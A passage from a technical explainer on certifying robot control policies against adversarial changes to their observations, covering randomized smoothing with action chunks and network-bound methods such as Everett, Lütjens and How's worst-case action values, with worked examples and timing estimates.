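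The combination might also reduce the problem of averaging across modes. If every noisy copy has to continue the same current chunk, most copies should stay on the side the robot has already chosen, so the average would lie within one mode. But the current chunk may come from an attacked observation, and continuing it passes its errors on to the next chunk. A bound on how far the current observation can move the median doesn't include this inherited error.

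The reward guarantee does cover chunks computed from earlier noisy observations, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues allows the policy to remember those observations, and such a chunk is a form of memory. The certifier has to measure the unattacked rewards with the real delays in place, and the policy has to use one noisy copy per evaluation, or the guarantee weakens as described above.

Asynchronous execution lets the robot keep moving while it computes the next actions, but it doesn't shorten the response time. With 29 copies and chunks of 50, the robot executes each action between 1.25 and 2.45 seconds after the observation it is based on. The balancing pole in the previous section needed a new decision within 0.23 seconds, so no chunk length makes 29 copies fast enough for it.

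### Bounds computed from the network

Other methods compute the worst case directly instead of using random noise. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) calculate how low each action's value could be, given the changes an attacker may have made to the observation. The agent then takes the action whose lowest possible value is highest.

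Suppose a robot approaches a pedestrian and can pass close by or take a detour. For the observed position, its network estimates a value of 10 for passing close and 8 for the detour. Across all the positions where the pedestrian could be, those values might fall as low as 2 for passing close and 7 for the detour. An ordinary agent passes close, but the robust agent takes the detour because its worst case is better. The action values also reflect how the pedestrian is likely to move, so this method does more than add a safety margin around the pedestrian.

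Some algorithms find these minimums exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly for every large network. Exact methods are therefore too slow for many robots. Everett and colleagues instead pass ranges through the network, layer by layer, and accept a less precise answer. Most units in such a network output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the output lies between two straight lines:

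u·z/(u − l) and u·(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, the two lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Combining such lines for all units gives a lower limit on each action value that holds for every permitted observation. This limit is usually lower than the true minimum, because the region between the lines includes outputs that the unit never produces.

This guarantee suits a closed loop in some respects. The agent computes it around the observation it receives, so it applies in whatever state an attack has led to. It has no sampling error, and the agent always has an action to take. It also allows a separate limit for each measurement, such as 10 cm for a position and 2° for an angle. When every input value can change, this method doesn't have to divide its radius by the square root of the number of values, as smoothing does.

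However, the guarantee covers the network's estimate of the action value, not the reward the agent will collect. If the network overestimates the value of the detour, the lower limit may also be too high. The estimate also assumes that the agent acts well afterwards, but the attacker may keep altering what the agent observes. Everett and colleagues describe the use of action values as a first step towards certifying feedback loops. They tested the method in CartPole, Pong and simulated encounters with pedestrians, all with discrete actions.

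Fast-Lin, the method that Everett and colleagues build on, can check a handwritten-digit classifier in under 200 ms per image. For an arm that executes 20 actions a second, 200 ms is four times the 50 ms control period.

Larger networks are much harder to bound. To bound one unit, the method traces its input back to the observation, which takes about as much work as running the earlier layers once. It repeats this for every hidden unit, so a network with thousands of them needs thousands of partial evaluations. The gaps between the straight lines also add up from layer to layer, so in a deep network every action's lower limit can become too low to help the agent choose.

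For a network as small as the quadrotor policy, computing the bounds and evaluating 30 noisy copies would each take well under a millisecond. Bounds are fast mainly where sampling is fast too, so the reason to prefer them there is the kind of guarantee they give.
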